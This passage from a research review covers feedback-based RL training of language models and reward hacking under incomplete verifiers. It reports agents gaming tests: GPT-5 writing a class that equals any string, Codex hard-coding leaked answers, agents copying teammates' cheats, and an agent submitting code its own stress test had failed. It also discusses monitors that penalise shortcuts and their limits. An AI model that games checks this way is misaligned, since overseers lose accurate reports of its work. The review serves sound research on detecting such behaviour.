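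In another study the review covers, Kara and Ersoy tested localised feedback by giving the teacher a critique that copied the correct steps of an attempt and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students trained this way scored 5.3 points higher than students whose teacher read the reference solution, and 16.1 points higher than students trained with GRPO. The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions throughout the answer, even where the student was right, while the critique changed them only at the errors. A separate model wrote the critiques, so the gain may partly reflect that model's skill.

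### Three proposed remedies

**Distributional DAgger.** Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) that SDPO's loss can make a student worse even when the teacher is better than the student. Suppose there are three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The table uses invented probabilities and applies an idealised small update directly to them.

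| Answer | Reward | Student (%) | Teacher (%) | Student after SDPO step (%) | Student after DistIL step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5 | 60 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 70 | 15 | 65.6 | 64.5 |
| Bad | 0 | 25 | 25 | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Average reward | | 0.400 | 0.675 | 0.398 | 0.428 |

The SDPO step multiplies each answer's probability by a small power of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The mediocre answer's probability falls sharply because the student assigns it a much higher probability than the teacher does. Rescaling gives some of the lost probability to the bad answer, even though the teacher and student assign that answer the same probability, and the average reward falls.

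DistIL, the proposed alternative, moves the student part of the way towards the teacher's probabilities, in this case a tenth. It builds on DAgger, a 2011 imitation-learning algorithm in which an expert advises a learner in the situations the learner actually reaches. DistIL replaces the reverse KL divergence with cross-entropy, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. It also assigns earlier tokens part of the penalty for later disagreements between student and teacher. Hübotter and colleagues had tried a similar correction in SDPO without measurable gains, so the change of loss may matter more.

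With Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1% on science questions, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. The coding evaluation uses SDPO's split between public and private tests, so its results have the same limitation as SDPO's when used as evidence about new problems.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained on 738 mathematics problems that were too hard for GRPO to make any progress on, this time with worked solutions as feedback. On AIME 2025, a 30-question test, DistIL led the next-best method by 3.8 points with one model and 1.4 with another, equivalent to about 1.1 and 0.4 questions.

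DistIL corrects the direction of the update but does not remove the leakage problem. Its guarantee assumes that the teacher earns more reward than the student, and its loss still trains the student to match a teacher that has information the student lacks. That loss is a cross-entropy, which differs from the forward KL divergence only by a term that the student can't affect, so the mutual-information argument applies to it directly.

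DemoPSD, a disagreement-modulated form of self-distillation summarised by Robert and Qader, decides at each token how closely to follow the teacher. It follows the teacher when the two sets of predictions are similar and ignores it when they differ too much, on the theory that large differences come from the hidden information. Robert and Qader report that it outperformed both GRPO and SDPO while preserving diversity. However, the rule can also ignore corrections prompted by an error message. If a token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the drop may be a sign of leakage, but the token may also be the mistake that the message identified.

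**Self-distilled RLVR.** Yang and colleagues let the reward decide whether each token becomes more or less likely, and use the teacher only to adjust by how much. Their method, RLSD, starts from the GRPO advantage A of the whole answer:

advantage of a token = A × [ (1 − λ) + λ × clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) ]

If the answer succeeded, w is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's. If it failed, w is the inverse. The clip keeps w between 0.8 and 1.2, and λ starts at 0.5. Suppose an answer failed with A = −1. A token with probability 0.6 under the student and 0.1 under the teacher has w = 6, which the clip reduces to 1.2, so its advantage is −1.1. A token with probability 0.05 under the student and 0.5 under the teacher has w = 0.1, which the clip raises to 0.8, so its advantage is −0.9, whereas SDPO would have reinforced it.

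On five image-reasoning benchmarks, RLSD averaged 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for GRPO. After 200 steps, it also outperformed GRPO trained for 400. This is a large gain for such a small adjustment. In the published settings, the teacher can change an advantage by at most 10%, and λ falls to zero over the first 50 steps, after which the method is the same as GRPO. RLSD's teacher received only the correct final answer, so the experiment provides no evidence about error messages.

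The safeguard also removes the main reason for using error messages in training. Like GRPO, RLSD gets no training signal when every attempt at a question fails, regardless of the feedback given to the teacher.

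## Incomplete verifiers, leaked answers and reward hacking

An agent can sometimes satisfy a verifier without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. A more informative verifier can make this easier, because the feedback that helps the agent fix its work also describes the test it has to pass.

### "Expected 42, got 17"

Suppose an agent has to write a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, but its first program adds up the odd ones. The verifier runs the program on the list 17, 20, 22 and prints "expected 42, got 17". The agent can then pass the test by correcting the program to select even numbers, or by adding a line that returns 42 whenever the list is 17, 20, 22 and leaving the mistake in place.

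A verifier like this can mislead in three ways:

- **It may not test what matters.** Suppose the repaired program also discards repeated numbers before adding. If no test list contains a repeat, every test passes and no message mentions the error.
- **Its message may reveal the expected answer.** The agent can copy 42 without knowing how to calculate it. After a bare "fail", it would have to work out the sum or guess.
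- **Its message may show which condition to satisfy.** The words "expected" and "got" suggest that the verifier compares two values. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, and so pass every test of this kind.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports that GPT-5 used the third trick. A test for the web framework Django required one error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrote a class that compared as equal to any string.

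Leaving expected outputs out of the feedback also removes information that helps models write correct programs without cheating. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), five models wrote programs from prompts that included example inputs, either alone or with the correct outputs. On the benchmark MBPP+, adding the outputs raised success on held-out tests by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

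### A failure report that leaked its answers

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) accidentally leaked answers to the coding agents they were testing. The agents wrote software that uses noisy transcripts to identify which verses of the Quran a person has recited. Each agent revised its program for up to an hour or 30 experiments and kept the changes that lowered an error score. When the program got a recording wrong, the failure report included the correct verse numbers.

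Three runs of OpenAI's Codex reached an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for three runs of Claude Code. But the Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while the Claude programs contained none. One Codex program mapped a particular garbled transcript straight to its answer. The count included every verse number in the code, so a few may be legitimate constants.

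The researchers then set aside 107 of the 258 recordings for a hidden test, told the agents about the test, removed the correct answers from the failure report, and isolated the runs from one another. The new Codex programs contained no hard-coded verse numbers. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the leaked answers alone mattered.

Codex could also write a good general program. Its average error in identifying and separating verses in the hidden recordings was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude. One Codex run did worse on the full score because it misclassified a recording of something else as a recitation.

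### What hidden tests catch and what they miss

The usual safeguard, as in RLEF, is to add hidden tests to the visible ones. In the example above, a hidden test might use the list 1, 2, 4. The correct sum is 6, but the hard-coded program returns 1.

Hidden tests work best when they are a different kind of test from the visible ones. For a database task in *SpecBench* (2026), the visible tests check three query commands one at a time, and the hidden tests check them in combination.

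The gap between the two scores can be large. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, one of the resulting agents scored 100 on the development cases and 28.3 on the hidden ones. In *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), agents had to infer a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Of the 42 runs that failed the hidden tests, 36 had matched every visible example in the final stage. Their programs averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for the successful ones, which suggests the agents had patched individual cases instead of finding the rule.

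*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a gap between scores on visible and hidden cases doesn't prove that an agent cheated, because a legitimate program can also fail on new inputs. The hidden cases may simply be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026) controls for difficulty by scoring a fixed reference design on both sets. In a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap was 0.107 points of reward larger than the gap for the best-known designs, so harder cases could not explain all of the agents' gap.

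Hidden tests can also miss errors. If neither set contains a list with a repeated number, the program that discards repeats passes both. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a software library. When they could use the tests while working, they put the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. Tests of behaviour can't detect this unless they also check which code produced the behaviour.

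Hidden tests also cannot guide a repair. Once every visible test passes, the agent has no reported failure to work from, as with the regular expressions that passed all 24 checks and were still wrong. If developers use hidden scores to choose between programs, those scores are no longer an independent measure. Askarbekuly and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to the program they put into production.

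### A verifier that checks only the last two digits

Training can build a verifier's mistakes into the model's weights. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) demonstrated this with a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but began with wrong ones.

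Suppose the correct answer is 471938 and the hint is 502638. Copying the hint earns a reward of 1, the same as solving the task. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The researchers had made this outcome likely by first fine-tuning the model on a mixture of answers, of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but acceptable to the verifier, and 40% would be rejected. The experiment shows that GRPO can amplify an existing tendency to give wrong answers that the verifier accepts, but not how often that tendency arises.

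Their theory explains how reward can rise while correctness falls. Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q), while the average reward is just p. Suppose p rises from 60% to 90% and q rises from 30% to 60%. The reward rises by half, but correct answers fall from 42% to 36%. In general, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

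p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers. The shift towards errors can reinforce itself, because accepted errors influence each update more as they become more common.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't show whether the verifier accepts wrong answers. Two versions of a task can have the same verifier, even if every accepted answer is correct in one version and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same kind of record. No monitor that relies only on this record can tell the two versions apart, and no correction based on it is guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers. The proof does not apply to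 a person or model that can solve the task, because they bring outside information.

The proof concerns a 0/1 reward, but the same reasoning applies to a detailed report based on the same checks, because the report still omits whatever the checks don't cover. For example, the message "last two digits: expected 38, got 36" contains nothing about the first four digits.

Audits supply the missing information by revealing whether an accepted answer is correct. The method makes the errors they find less likely, but removes any part of that correction that would change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. The trained model was correct 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were. These audits were always right, and a quarter of all accepted answers would be far too many for people to check in a large training run.

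The penalty for failing an audit also matters. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studied programming problems on which a model could cheat by defining its own tests. When a cheat that failed an audit earned the same reward as an ordinary failure, successful cheats still made up between 1.4% and 21.1% of responses late in training, depending on the run. When it instead earned a reward as far below that of an ordinary failure as the reward for success was above it, successful cheats disappeared in all three runs. The milder penalty may have failed because some correct programs also defined their own tests, and rewarding those programs reinforced the behavior.

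### The limits of four kinds of verifier

*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, examines four kinds of verifier for coding agents. It argues that a verifier should be efficient enough for training, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to exploit, but that most verifiers meet only two of these criteria.

Tests are easy to run but cover only part of what a user wants. Agents tailored their code to the visible tests in 30.0% of runs, and 51.6% of those runs passed, below the 60.0% average. They retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of runs, but 72.3% of those passed. A monitor was therefore added to read the agent's commands and penalise shortcuts during training. On three benchmarks, the average share of tasks passed through a monitored shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

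The overall pass rate, which is the sum of these figures, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone who looked only at the score would have preferred the agent that cheated. The same monitor also labels passes as clean, and it may miss some shortcuts.

**Language-model judges** can assess both the code and the appearance of a web page. One judge with a detailed checklist ranked eight models much as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, which matter more for training. Judges that saw only code and screenshots rewarded longer code, and models learned to write it. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this problem.

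**Users** know best what they want, but they rarely say when an agent has provided it. After the opening request, 76.6% of their messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Users also sometimes reject work that follows their instructions. Their feedback was still useful for training. On an internal benchmark, a model trained on approval and disapproval of particular parts of a conversation solved 28.1% of tasks, compared with 14.8% for a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

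**An agent acting as evaluator** can inspect a whole software project when no set of tests could cover it. The first versions often approved code without running it, and some repaired the project before grading it or excused failed tests. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%. Adding more rules lowered this to 59.6%.

### Do repeated attempts with feedback raise cheating?

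ImpossibleBench offers the most direct evidence that models exploit flawed tests. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description, then told models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by disobeying that instruction. When the tests contained a single wrong expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software repositories.

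Letting models submit several times, with feedback about failed tests, increased both cheating and honest success. Averaged over the models, cheating on tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%. The comparison changes both the number of attempts and the feedback, so it does not separate their effects. The models could also read the test files throughout, so the failure messages may have added little information.

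Other changes had larger effects. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but models also solved fewer tasks honestly. Letting models stop and flag a faulty task cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used similar tasks with one faulty test. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents in teams who were not told this and had no earlier work to look at, 4 cheated. When agents saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated.

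Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too. Agents can therefore learn how to cheat from a record of failed attempts, as well as what to avoid. This matters for systems such as Meta-Harness that keep every attempt for the editor to read.

Models differ widely in how they respond to cheats they have seen. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied a different setting and found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of hack in 52% to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

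Nobody appears to have tested whether a detailed report causes more cheating than a bare score when agents have the same number of attempts. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) compares the two kinds of feedback, but it measures success rather than cheating. One model passed 8 of 15 runs with pass-or-fail feedback and 10 of 15 with detailed feedback.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, measured how often programs that pass the visible tests fail the hidden ones, which is closer to a measure of cheating. They started from the same 465 programs in each condition and allowed up to two revisions.

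| Feedback | Programs that passed the visible tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Raw test logs | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
| Structured report | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |

With either kind of feedback, another 147 programs passed the visible tests, but about a quarter of those failed the hidden tests. These failures are not necessarily cheating, since a legitimate repair can fix the reported case and miss a related one. Feedback still raised the number of programs that passed both sets of tests from 201 to about 310. Structuring the feedback made almost no difference, but both kinds described the failures in detail, so the comparison can't show what effect a bare score would have had.

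### A counterexample to a rewarded program

A detailed report can also help people catch a verifier's mistakes, because it gives them evidence to inspect. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system for this purpose in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*. One language model breaks an agent's work into claims. Another lists what the task requires without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't redefine success as passing the tests it was given. Other models choose the checks, run them and review the evidence. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict, and never counts a crashed or missing check as a pass. The system saves all this as a certificate that others can inspect and rerun.

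Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because in the others all five attempts had passed or all had failed. The system chose a successful attempt for 30 of the 36, compared with 24 for a score-based judge using the same model. Over all 89 tasks, the totals were 80 for the system and 74 for the judge.

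The lead is less secure than it looks. The strongest published version of the score-based judge, which used a different model, got about 28 of the 36. The scoring rule also gives credit for a tie for first place if any of the tied attempts succeeded. This may favour a system that sorts attempts into a few verdicts over one that gives finely graded scores.

One certificate exposed a mistake in the benchmark. The task was to find the largest eigenvalue λ of a matrix A and a matching eigenvector v faster than a standard library. The answer had to satisfy Av = λv within a small tolerance. For a two-by-two matrix with first row a, b, the submitted program used the vector (b, λ − a), which is correct in exact arithmetic.

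The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program failed. The matrix's first row was roughly (−5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³), and its second was roughly (−0.53, 0.93). The computer can't represent the small difference between λ and a at that size, so it computed λ − a as exactly zero. The program returned the vector v = (−1, 0), for which the second entry of Av was 0.53 but that of λv was 0.

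The benchmark had given this program full reward. The benchmark's correctness tests used one ordinary random matrix of each size, and its speed test never checked the program's output. The certificate records the matrix, the output and both sides of the failed equation, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it looks more like a numerical bug that an incomplete verifier missed. The agent was optimizing for speed, as instructed. However, its own later stress test had also failed on a two-by-two matrix, and the agent submitted the faulty code anyway.

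The system can also return counterexamples while an agent is still working. With them, agents solved 11 of 12 advanced mathematics tasks, up from 8, 73 of 87 command-line tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 cybersecurity tasks, up from 37. Runs also took about ten times as long, and no control group received extra time or attempts without the counterexamples.

A certificate can still be wrong. In two of the six tasks where the system chose badly, it approved a failed attempt after relying on data the agent had produced. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read one requirement too literally. The researchers could find these errors because the certificates recorded the checks behind each verdict.
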